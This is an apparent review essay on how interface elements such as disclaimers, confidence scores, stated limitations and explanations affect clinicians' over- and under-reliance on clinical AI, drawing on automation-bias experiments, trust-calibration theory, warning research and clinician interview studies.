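# Setting accurate user expectations for clinical AI through interface and explanation design

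## Over-reliance on clinical AI and the parts of an interface meant to limit it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, predictions or alerts about a particular patient. Some older, simple tools warn prescribers when two drugs interact. Newer tools mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or propose a diagnosis from a written case history. People also use the term more broadly. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which of these programs count as medical devices, cites a description that also includes guidelines, order sets and documentation templates.

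Clinical AI can benefit patients. In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 105,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, compares that result with a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old language model, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. An accurate tool does not by itself produce accurate decisions, because the clinician still chooses when to follow it. Many designers want the interface to inform that choice by showing what the tool is for, how well it performs and where it fails, as in the proposal for CardioAI, a tool to monitor the hearts of cancer patients.

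### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Over-reliance means following a tool's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong.

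All three terms describe behaviour, while trust is an attitude that may not match it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that people may trust a system highly without assessing its advice, or depend on one they distrust because they have to. A questionnaire that finds clinicians "trust the tool more" after a redesign therefore does not show whether they now catch its mistakes.

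Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking, is one common source of over-reliance. It leads to errors of commission, in which the clinician acts on wrong advice, for instance by withholding a safe drug after a false alarm. It also leads to errors of omission, in which the clinician misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omissions are hard to address through an interface because there is no output on the screen to put a caution beside. FDA adds that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information.

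Whether users more often over-rely on clinical AI or wrongly dismiss its advice depends on the setting and the user. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, report that beginners are more prone to over-reliance because they are worse at spotting a tool's mistakes, while experts may be more inclined to dismiss sound advice. They also cite controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which doctors rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

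### The mammography experiment

The best-known figures on automation bias in medicine come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which runs from clearly benign to highly suspicious. The category largely decides what happens to the patient next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category that they believed a new AI system had proposed, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

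Inexperienced readers categorized 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

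These figures compare readings made with right and wrong AI suggestions, so they don't show how accurate the readers would have been without AI. If an inexperienced reader would have scored 60% alone, right advice added 20 points and wrong advice took away 40. If the same reader would have scored 75% alone, wrong advice accounts for 55 of the 60 points between the two figures. Sánchez also notes that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of products in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The very experienced group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the press release from the journal's publisher. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it can't reliably show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

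Experiments with an unaided baseline support the first of those conclusions for both kinds of error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs in simulated cases, each containing one genuine prescribing error. The students missed the error in 49% of cases without decision support, 8% with correct alerts, and 78% when the software failed to flag it. False alarms led them to withhold a safe drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without support. Students made these mistakes even though the researchers had told all of them beforehand that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Because every group received this warning, the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

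*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a real product rather than a simulated one. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI support. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On the AI's 14 false alarms, however, they did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of cases compared with 21% without it, which is the opposite of what a simple account of automation bias predicts. The aided reading always came second, which may explain part of the change.

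The evidence is mixed on how much experience protects doctors from over-relying on AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. False alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a similar split among 20 radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. When the risk estimates were wrong, correct management decisions fell from 77% to 45% among junior residents and from 91% to 89% among senior ones. Those residents read written descriptions of the findings, not images. Senior doctors may find it easier to check a risk estimate against a written finding than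 to re-read a mammogram, which might explain why experts faltered in the study by Dratsch and colleagues but not in these two experiments.

### What the interface can tell the user

*Show me the evidence* sorts the remedies for over-reliance into two groups. The first makes users weigh the evidence themselves. It includes cognitive forcing, in which the software might withhold its advice until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. The second helps users better understand the tool and its reliability, and includes most of what designers put on the screen. The wordings below are illustrative.

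| Measure | What the user learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of role and intended use | The task, patients, users and setting for which the makers built and tested the tool | "For radiologists reading screening mammograms. Does not replace a second reader." |
| Tooltip | The meaning of an item on the screen, in a note that opens when the pointer rests on it | Over "Risk 0.7": "Estimated chance of sepsis in the next 6 hours" |
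| Stated limitation | A condition under which the tool is unreliable or unsuitable | "Less accurate in patients with breast implants" |
| Disclaimer | That any output may be wrong, with no hint as to which | "AI can make mistakes" |
| Colour code | A grade, whose meaning depends on what the designer has tied it to | Red, amber, green |
| Confidence score | The tool's own estimate of how likely this output is to be right | "Confidence: 62%" |
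| Explanation | Why the tool gave this output | A heat map over the image, or a list of the factors that weighed most |
| Model label | Purpose, performance, limits and warnings in a short standard summary | A one-page panel behind an "About this model" button |
| Out-of-scope block | That this case lies outside the intended use, so the tool gives no result | "No result: patient is under 18" |

Disclaimers, model labels and statements of intended use are the same for every patient, even when the tool fails. They can only make users more or less wary of the tool in general, unless users work out for themselves that it is more likely to fail for a particular patient. Confidence scores change from case to case, and explanations can too. A stated limitation can be shown all the time or only when it applies, such as when the patient's record shows an implant. An out-of-scope block goes further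 than any of these because it withholds the advice, so users cannot follow it.

Where a message appears also matters. FDA recommends that makers who want their software to fall outside device regulation identify the intended user, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe how they developed and validated the algorithm. It accepts this information in "the software or labeling", so a manual may be enough. But it recommends that the output itself include facts about the individual patient, such as missing or corrupted data. FDA also warns against information overload, and showing all nine measures on one screen would be an example.

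After the mammography experiment, Dratsch proposed some of the same remedies. According to RSNA, these included showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The experiment tested none of these. Its interface did include a heat map that readers could switch on and off, and they still followed wrong suggestions. But there was no comparison group without the heat map, so the results don't show whether it helped or hurt.

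### Warnings about the patient and warnings about the tool

The same colour can mark either an output alert, which is a signal about the patient or the clinician's decision, or a warning about the tool itself. Readers who heed an output alert rely on the tool more, while those who heed a warning about the tool rely on it less. For example, a red box around a shadow on a mammogram is an output alert, but a red banner next to it stating that the makers never tested the tool on patients with implants is a warning about the tool. The colour-coded alerts in Kenyan clinics grade the clinician's decision, so they are also output alerts.

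Output alerts are useful when they are right, as the drop in missed prescribing errors from 49% to 8% shows. When they are wrong, they mislead clinicians, as did the false alarms studied by Lyell and colleagues, which were output alerts. Reassuring signals may be riskier still. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A green light, or the absence of a red one, gives the clinician a reason to stop looking. Colour-coded alerts meant to make users more careful may therefore increase their attention to the patient but reduce their scrutiny of the software.

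Percentages can cause the same confusion. The residents in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues saw the "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, which describes the patient rather than the tool's confidence. A tool can report a 5% risk for a kind of case on which it has an excellent record, or for a type of patient on whom nobody has tested it. A 5% risk does not mean that the tool is 5% or 95% confident. If the screen shows only a percentage or an amber dot, users have to guess whether it describes the patient's risk or the tool's confidence.

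### Judging a measure on both kinds of error

Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions about 100 patients and is right in 80 cases. Users follow it in 72 of those 80 cases and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. If rejecting the tool's answer means choosing the opposite one, users are correct in the 72 cases where they followed right advice and the 6 where they rejected wrong advice. That makes 78 correct decisions, two fewer than if they had always followed the tool.

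The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that users follow, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Adding the same warning to every case makes users warier of all the tool's advice, whereas a selective cue appears mostly where the tool is wrong.

| Interface | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
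|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 14 | 10% | 70% | 78 |
| Blanket warning | 60 | 10 | 25% | 50% | 70 |
| Selective cue | 70 | 6 | 12.5% | 30% | 84 |

A study that reported only over-reliance would call the blanket warning a success, since the rate falls from 70% to 50%. Patients would be worse off by eight correct decisions. The reason is that right advice is so much more common than wrong advice. If *p* is the share of cases in which the tool is right, *u* the under-reliance rate and *o* the over-reliance rate, the share of correct decisions is

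*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

A warning raises that total only if it lowers *o* by more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the amount by which it raises *u*. That factor is 4 for a tool that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, so a better tool makes it harder for an indiscriminate warning to raise the total.

The example assumes that users who reject wrong advice then reach the right answer. This holds for yes-or-no questions but not for a scale with several categories, such as BI-RADS, where a reader can reject one wrong category and pick another. If users are right in only half of the cases where they reject wrong advice, the three totals become 75, 65 and 77, and the selective cue gains two correct decisions instead of six.

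It also counts all errors alike. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues against this because a health worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, whereas caution is usually safe. The blanket warning prevents 4 errors of over-reliance and causes 12 of under-reliance, so it is worth having only if following bad advice does more than three times as much harm as ignoring good advice. That may well be true for drug doses, but it is doubtful for a screening tool, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct flag can leave a cancer untreated.

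*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some measures, including cognitive forcing, reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Judging a measure therefore requires both rates, but much of the research reports only one. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 gave an over-reliance rate and 8 an under-reliance rate. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, so there is even less data on clinicians.

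A single overall score for appropriate reliance can hide how well people catch wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested ways to present AI advice drawn from several types of data. Adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was laid out. But participants corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

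Even together, the two rates don't show whether the advice changed the user's answer, because a user who "follows" right advice may have reached the same answer alone. Most of the experiments in the review therefore ask for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often people abandon a wrong first answer for right advice, and how often they keep a right first answer despite wrong advice. This design is less realistic, since writing down an answer first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, and few clinical tools require it.

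## Theory: when knowing a tool's limits should change what users do

Over-reliance and under-reliance rates describe what users do with a tool's advice, but judging whether on-screen information could improve those rates also requires a standard for what users should do. If all errors do equal harm, a clinician should follow the tool on a case only if it is more likely than the clinician to be right on cases of that kind. Existing models of reliance use similar factors: how often people think the AI is right, how often they think they are right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*).

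### The decision rule in numbers

Suppose a clinic's cases fall into two kinds, with these illustrative figures:

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Tool is right | Clinician alone is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 95% | 82% |
| Rare | 20% | 45% | 72% |
| All | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The bottom row is the weighted average of the other two. For the tool, it is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%. A clinician who knows only the bottom row should follow the tool every time, and will be right in 85% of cases. A clinician who also knows that the tool is weak on rare cases should follow it on the common ones and use their own judgement on the rare ones, and will be right in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 72% = 90.4% of cases.

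In 1,000 cases the tool makes 150 mistakes, 110 of them in the 200 rare cases and 40 in the 800 common ones. Even a clinician who applies the rule perfectly will accept the 40 mistakes in common cases, because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the 760 common cases the tool gets right. A stated limitation can reduce over-reliance, but designers should not expect it to eliminate the problem.

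Knowing a tool's limits helps only in cases where the tool is less accurate than the clinician, not in every case where it is less accurate than usual. If the tool were right in 75% of rare cases, it would still be "less accurate" there, but a clinician who is right in 72% of them would do slightly worse by ignoring it. The best response also depends on the user. A junior doctor who gets 40% of rare cases right should follow the tool even if it is right in only 45% of them. Neither doctor could decide whether to follow the tool just from a warning that it is "less accurate in rare cases".

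Clinicians also need to know their own accuracy, ideally for each kind of case, but probably few do. A clinician who wrongly believes they are right 97% of the time will ignore the tool and score 80%, whatever the screen shows. One who believes they are right on only 40% of rare cases, when the true figure is 72%, will keep following the tool on those cases and stay at 85%. There is some evidence that people misjudge how their own accuracy compares with a machine's. Lee and See's 2004 review of why people rely on machines, *Trust in automation*, cites an experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

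The rule also assumes that clinicians can recognise a rare case when they meet one. Let *s* be the share of rare cases in which they set the tool aside, as they should, and *f* the share of common cases in which they set it aside by mistake. Setting it aside gains 27 percentage points of accuracy on a rare case (72 − 45) and loses 13 on a common one (95 − 82). Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives an overall accuracy, in per cent, of

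85 + 5.4*s* − 10.4*f*.

A clinician who spots 70% of the rare cases and mistakes 10% of the common ones for rare scores 87.7%. One who spots only half of the rare cases and mistakes 30% of the common ones scores 84.6%, slightly less than a clinician who doesn't know about the limitation. This assumes that the cases a clinician labels rare are no easier or harder than others of their kind. Rare cases are easy to recognize if "rare" means a patient with breast implants, but much harder if it means a patient with a rare disease, because the clinician would have to suspect that disease before knowing whether to trust the tool's diagnosis.

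The 72% figure is another weak point because it describes unaided work, and the NHS readers in the study by Taib and colleagues did worse on cancers the AI missed once they could see its output. If clinicians are drawn towards the tool's answer even when they know it is unreliable, the interface may need to show the limitation before the answer.

### Matching trust to the case

Lee and See wrote about autopilots and industrial plants, where people had trusted automation both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance, so designers should aim for trust that matches what the machine can do, even where that means less trust.

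Lee and See distinguish three ways trust can match a machine's capability. Trust calibration is the fit between a person's level of trust and the machine's capability. (It differs from the calibration of a confidence score, which compares the tool's stated confidence with how often it is right.) Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and situations or to the system as a whole. A clinician who knows only that the tool is right 85% of the time may have well-calibrated trust overall, but that trust has no specificity, which in the worked example means a loss of 5.4 points. This is why Lee and See recommend showing how past performance depends on the situation.

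Their account also implies that disclosing a weakness can protect trust. In the studies they review, people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, and a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one. A clinician who knows that a tool does badly on rare cases can attribute an error to that weakness and keep following the tool on common cases. Without that knowledge, they might abandon the tool after the same error. Stated limitations might therefore reduce under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

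Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (how well the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Accuracy figures, explanations and statements of intended use roughly correspond to these three categories. Each can raise or lower trust. In one study, operators read a description of what an automatic controller was for and began with a high level of trust in its purpose. A statement of intended use could therefore work partly as an endorsement, even though a designer may regard it as a limit.

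Lee and See argue that information is not enough, because feelings influence trust more than analysis does. They cite studies in which cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust websites more, although neither has any obvious link to how well a system works. Workload, time and self-confidence also affect reliance. Self-confidence may cause the most trouble for clinical AI, because people who doubt themselves rely more on automation. In the example, the clinician's accuracy falls by 10 points on rare cases and the tool's by 50. A clinician who notices their own difficulty with rare cases but doesn't know about the tool's will rely on it most where it is least accurate. Most of the experiments behind this account used simplified simulations of industrial plants and vehicles, so applying it to diagnosis is an extrapolation.

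### What a system can do and how well it does it

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) is a more practical source for designers of everyday software. It condenses 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines, two of which apply when someone starts using a system. The first is to make clear what the system can do, and the second is to make clear how well it can do it. A tool that lists every condition it can detect meets only the first, and users could easily take a long list of abilities for a sign of quality.

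Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners look for examples of each guideline in 20 consumer products. In five instances, even these professionals confused what a system can do with how well it does it, so the team reworded the guidelines on both. Participants also found that products more often violated than followed the guidelines on stating how well a system works and explaining why it did what it did. The study tested whether the guidelines were relevant and clear, but did not measure whether products that follow them produce better decisions.

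Under the guideline on quality, designers should convey how often the system may make mistakes. To apply the decision rule, users also need to know in which cases it makes them. One participant rated a music app's phrase "we think you'll like" as a clear application of the guideline. That phrase is enough for choosing a song, but its clinical equivalent is a disclaimer, which would leave the clinician in the earlier example no better able to decide what to do.

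A recent tool for predicting diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, shows the gap between the two kinds of information. *DR-LabStack* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026) presents a website where clinicians enter laboratory results and other patient data into one of four models. The site describes the models' methods and links to the research behind them, but it gives the result only as "High Risk" or "Low Risk", with no probability or measure of uncertainty. The models also produce different kinds of output, so "High Risk" may not mean the same thing from one model to another. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, do not offer the site for decisions about patient care, and have not yet evaluated it with clinicians.

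Another of the 18 guidelines is to scale back a service when the system is uncertain about the user's goals. Amershi and colleagues merged two earlier recommendations into it, one on telling users when to take control and one on handing over to a human. An out-of-scope block applies the same idea to uncertainty about the patient. If the software could identify every rare case and withhold its answer, the clinician in the example would reach 90.4% without having to recognise the case or remember a limitation. This is consistent with safety standards, which rank removing a hazard above warning about it.

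### The cost of checking

A clinician may know that a tool is weak on a case and still accept its answer because checking takes more work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute over-reliance to this trade-off. People can accept the AI's answer, verify it, or do the task alone, and they tend to choose whichever seems to offer the best return on their effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes verifying easy enough to compete with accepting. It doesn't do so if checking it takes as long as doing the task, which may be why so many earlier experiments found no benefit.

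They tested this in five experiments in which 731 crowd workers had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. Highlighting reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes but did not notably change it on small or medium ones, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. Highlighted paths also worked better than written directions ("left, up, right"), which participants had to trace onto the maze themselves. Paying more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

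The last experiment measured how much participants valued the explanations. They chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller sum for solving it with an explanation as well. They paid more for explanations that saved them more work. A highlighted path was worth about 17 credits more to them on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions.

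Mazes suit this theory unusually well, because if the AI's suggested path goes through a wall, its answer must be wrong. A heat map on a mammogram shows which area influenced the algorithm, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is cancer. The cost-benefit account therefore predicts that heat maps and lists of influential factors will do little to reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their explanations were "perfect", the stakes were low and none of the results came from practitioners in fields such as medicine.

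The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* partly supports the account. Its 208 participants could open the source documents on the same page with a click, and they relied on them whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. In an earlier study that offered links to outside sources, people clicked on any of them only 22–28% of the time. The tasks differed, so convenience may not fully explain the difference. But participants in the newer experiment used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, which suggests that people can read an easy explanation instead of checking.

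Whether a stated limitation changes what users do also depends on how much effort checking takes. Suppose a clinician will work through a case independently only if doing so raises the chance of a right answer by at least 10 points. On the rare cases in the example, the gain is 27 points, so a clinician who learns about the weakness will start checking. If the tool were right in 65% of rare cases, the gain would be only 7 points, and the clinician would keep accepting its answer despite knowing about the weakness. Users can learn from a stated limitation how much checking would help, and a good explanation makes checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing as working by making it take more effort to accept the tool's answer. Their experiments can't show how accuracy information affects these choices, because they deliberately withheld it to keep differences in trust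 from affecting the results.

### Where a warning can fail

None of this helps if clinicians never take in the information. Research on product and workplace warnings divides people's response to a warning into stages, and a failure at any stage can stop the process. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model in which people must notice a warning, understand it, find it consistent with what they believe and feel motivated to act before their behaviour changes. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) describes a later version that separates catching attention from holding it, and adds outside influences such as other people and poor lighting.

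If 80% of clinicians notice a limitation, 80% of those understand it, 80% of those believe it and 80% of those act on it, only 41% change their behaviour. In the worked example, average accuracy would then rise by 2.2 points instead of 5.4.

Each stage has a likely weak point in clinical software. Users may never open a tooltip, and they may not know what an amber dot means. Under the US standard for safety signs, at least 85% of people should understand a symbol, and designers could apply the same test to the dot. A clinician who has watched the tool succeed for months may not believe the warning, and one with a full waiting room may believe it but have no time to act. Wogalter and colleagues report that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space, which favours putting them on the results screen rather than in the manual. They also report that people are less likely to notice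 a warning the more often they see it. A disclaimer under every output is the extreme case, whereas a limitation shown only for rare cases would appear on one case in five.

According to Wogalter and colleagues, a good warning has a signal word, a description of the hazard, its consequences and an instruction for avoiding it. For the tool in the example, the warning might read, "Caution: rare case type. The tool is wrong in more than half of these cases and may miss treatable disease. Make your own diagnosis before viewing its answer." The warning "AI can make mistakes" describes the hazard only vaguely and omits the other three parts, and it's unclear what complying with it would mean.

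### Predictions and disagreements

| On the screen | Predicted effect | Account behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | If the tool beats the user overall, they follow it more everywhere, including where it is weak | Decision rule |
| Accuracy for each kind of case | Less over-reliance where the tool is weak, with no added under-reliance elsewhere | Decision rule, trust calibration |
| Statement of intended use | Higher initial trust, whatever the tool's accuracy | Trust calibration |
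| Explanation | Less over-reliance only if checking becomes easier than doing the task | Cost-benefit |
| Limitation shown only when it applies | An effect that outlasts that of a permanent disclaimer | Warnings research |

Researchers can test the first two rows against each other, and at least one experiment has compared overall with local accuracy figures. The conclusion can depend on which outcome a study measures. Suppose clinicians who had been following the tool haphazardly learned that it is right 85% of the time and they are right 80% of the time. Both their accuracy and their over-reliance could rise. A study measuring accuracy could then report the figure as a success, while one measuring over-reliance could report it as a failure.

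The two accounts lead to different predictions about explanations that users cannot easily check. Lee and See expect people to trust automation more when its workings seem understandable and suited to the task, so a plausible explanation could make users follow advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. On the cost-benefit account, an explanation that saves users no effort should not change over-reliance. A study could test these predictions by comparing users who see the explanations with users who see the same advice without them.

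Warning research and trust calibration theory also differ on how prominent a warning should be. Wogalter and colleagues link larger, bolder and more colourful warnings to greater compliance. Trust calibration theory implies that a warning can be so strong that users trust the tool less than they should.

The theories also differ on what happens over time. Under the decision rule, an accuracy figure is as useful on the hundredth case as on the first. According to warnings research, users will stop noticing it. Lee and See would also expect users' trust to change as they gain experience with the tool, with its worst failures affecting trust the most. An experiment that lasts one afternoon can't distinguish between these predictions.

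It is also unclear whether over-reliance is more or less common in medicine, where the stakes are high, than in the laboratory. Higher rewards reduced it in the maze experiments, and a patient's health is a stronger reason to check than a few cents. But clinicians have less time to check when other patients are waiting. Lee and See describe experiments in which people caught almost every automation failure when monitoring was their only task, but missed failures when they had other work to do. Experiments that vary stakes and workload separately would show which has the larger effect.

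## Interviews and co-design: what clinicians say they want to be told

Researchers who design clinical AI tools often begin by asking clinicians what they would need to know before using one. In theory, users should be told how accurate a tool is on each kind of case, and interviews can show whether clinicians want this information and would know how to use it. One such project produced the CardioAI prototype and a proposal to state a tool's role and limits on the screen.

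### The CardioAI dashboard

*CardioAI* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for spotting heart damage from cancer treatment. Early signs are faint and often appear at home, so patients wear a wristband that records heart rate, breathing, blood oxygen and skin temperature. They also report symptoms aloud to a smart speaker that runs on a language model. A separate model uses health records to estimate each patient's risk of heart damage.

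Clinicians see all of this on a dashboard. It shows the risk score alongside a definition, a graph of past scores, a breakdown of the most influential factors and a plain-language explanation written by a language model. A log of the patient's conversations marks normal reports in green, abnormal ones in yellow, and "red-flag" symptoms that may need urgent attention in red.

Wu and colleagues propose that designers show a tool's roles, capabilities and limitations in the interface, for instance through tooltips and colour cues. They prefer this to relying on training sessions, manuals and tutorials, which they say are not always practical or accessible. They hope showing this information in the interface will reduce over-reliance and inappropriate use.

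The features they describe mostly don't explain the tool's limits. Red alerts clinicians to an output rather than warning them about the tool. A definition helps them read the score but doesn't tell them which patients it is unreliable for. Wu and colleagues leave measures of uncertainty to future work.

The evidence behind the proposal is thin. The team held design sessions of 35 to 50 minutes with 11 clinicians from one hospital, four of whom later tried the prototype on invented patient data. Those four gave it an average usability score of 72 out of 100, which may be generous because they had helped to design it. The team did not measure whether the clinicians would follow a wrong risk score, or compare the dashboard with a version that lacked the definitions and colours.

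The sessions were more informative about what clinicians wanted from a score. One asked what had gone into it. Another wanted to know what to do about a high score, such as whether to refer the patient to a cardiologist. A third warned that her hospital's records system already showed so many risk scores that staff sometimes ignored them.

The most dangerous misunderstanding the clinicians feared was that a patient with chest pain would tell the chatbot and assume a doctor now knew. One cardiologist pointed out that if a patient reported chest pain at 9 pm on a Friday, nobody might look until Tuesday. Wu and colleagues use this fear as their main example of why a tool should state its limits, but their tooltips and colours are for the clinicians' dashboard. A warning for patients would have to come from the speaker as soon as they mentioned chest pain, perhaps as "Nobody is reading this now.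 Call an ambulance." Accuracy figures would not help, because the chatbot could record the symptom perfectly and the patient would still be in danger. The hospital would also have to decide who reads these reports and when, which the clinicians said was unclear.

### What pathologists wanted to know before starting

*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues at Google, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted a general account of the tool at the outset: its known strengths and limitations, what its makers had optimised it for, and its "point of view", such as whether it tends to grade cancers severely. They compared this with getting a second opinion from a colleague whose standards they know.

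The request fits the decision rule but was hard to meet. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team tried to write such an account and found that much of the information did not exist. Pathologists wanted to know how the model performed on unusual or damaged samples, such as crushed tissue. The experts who labelled the images had recorded the cancer's grade but not these features, so the team couldn't calculate the model's accuracy on such samples. Expert labelling is expensive, so the team added the missing labels only later, when the model's progress had slowed and they wanted to find its errors.

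Even where figures existed, pathologists did not know how to use them, because they did not know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. The team therefore compared the model with general pathologists and used the result to write advice. Pathologists who were unsure whether a cancer belonged in grade group 1 or 2 were advised to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it suggested 1, because they may be about to grade the cancer too high. Users later singled this out as the most useful part of the materials. They can follow the advice without knowing their own accuracy. However, it only covers a situation in which the tool is likely to be right, so it can reduce under-reliance but won't help anyone catch the tool's mistakes.

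Twenty pathologists received the materials as a slide deck before they began, followed by short weekly reminders. They agreed with specialists more often and worked faster with the AI than without it. But all 20 had seen the slides, so the study can't show how much the slides contributed.

### Expectations that survived a briefing

*Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool* (Matthiesen, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of a tool for patients with implanted defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms. The tool estimates a patient's risk of a life-threatening rhythm in the heart's lower chambers within 30 days. Seven specialists at a Copenhagen hospital heard a presentation on its intended use, then worked through five past cases, deciding what to do in each before they saw the tool's output on paper. The output changed one of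 their 35 decisions.

Two of the cases concerned atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that the tool does not predict. The specialists agreed that the tool had supported their decision in 7 of the 14 walkthroughs of those cases, compared with 16 of the 21 walkthroughs of the other three cases. Some were also disappointed because they had hoped for groundbreaking insights or a tool that would outperform them. Matthiesen and colleagues conclude that expectations must match a tool's intended use and that training programmes are critical to this.

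The specialists' comments suggest that at least some of them understood the tool's scope well. One said that an atrial fibrillation case had nothing to do with the risk the tool predicts, and declined to use it there. Another complained that the researchers had picked the wrong cases. A statement of intended use is supposed to get clinicians to set a tool aside when it does not apply, although this looks like a failure on a questionnaire about usefulness. The briefing may have explained what the tool could do but not how much it would add to an expert's judgement.

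The printout's list of factors that raised or lowered the risk helped one specialist find a problem with the input. He noticed that the tool was relying on readings from a defibrillator that had recently been set to record everything. Specialists review these readings every day, so checking the list took him little effort. According to the cost-benefit account, explanations should help when they are this easy to check.

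### Requests for specific limits

In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) asked what information should accompany a clinical AI tool. They interviewed eight clinicians in the Netherlands and eight experts who develop or introduce healthcare AI, and showed all of them three existing formats for describing a model, including the Model Facts label. They did the study partly because such tools are misused. For example, INFLUENCE, a breast cancer tool, has been used for a treatment decision it was not built to inform.

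The clinicians wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model trained only on cancers at one stage of spread to the lymph nodes would suit a patient at the next stage. Another wanted to know about exclusions such as pregnancy or a body mass index over 30, because doctors lose sight of them in daily practice. Limits this specific are easy to apply, since the clinician usually knows whether a patient is pregnant. But they are only indirect evidence of accuracy, because a tool can do badly on a group that is well represented in its training data. Clinicians also asked for the number of patients in the data, which is even weaker evidence of accuracy for any one group.

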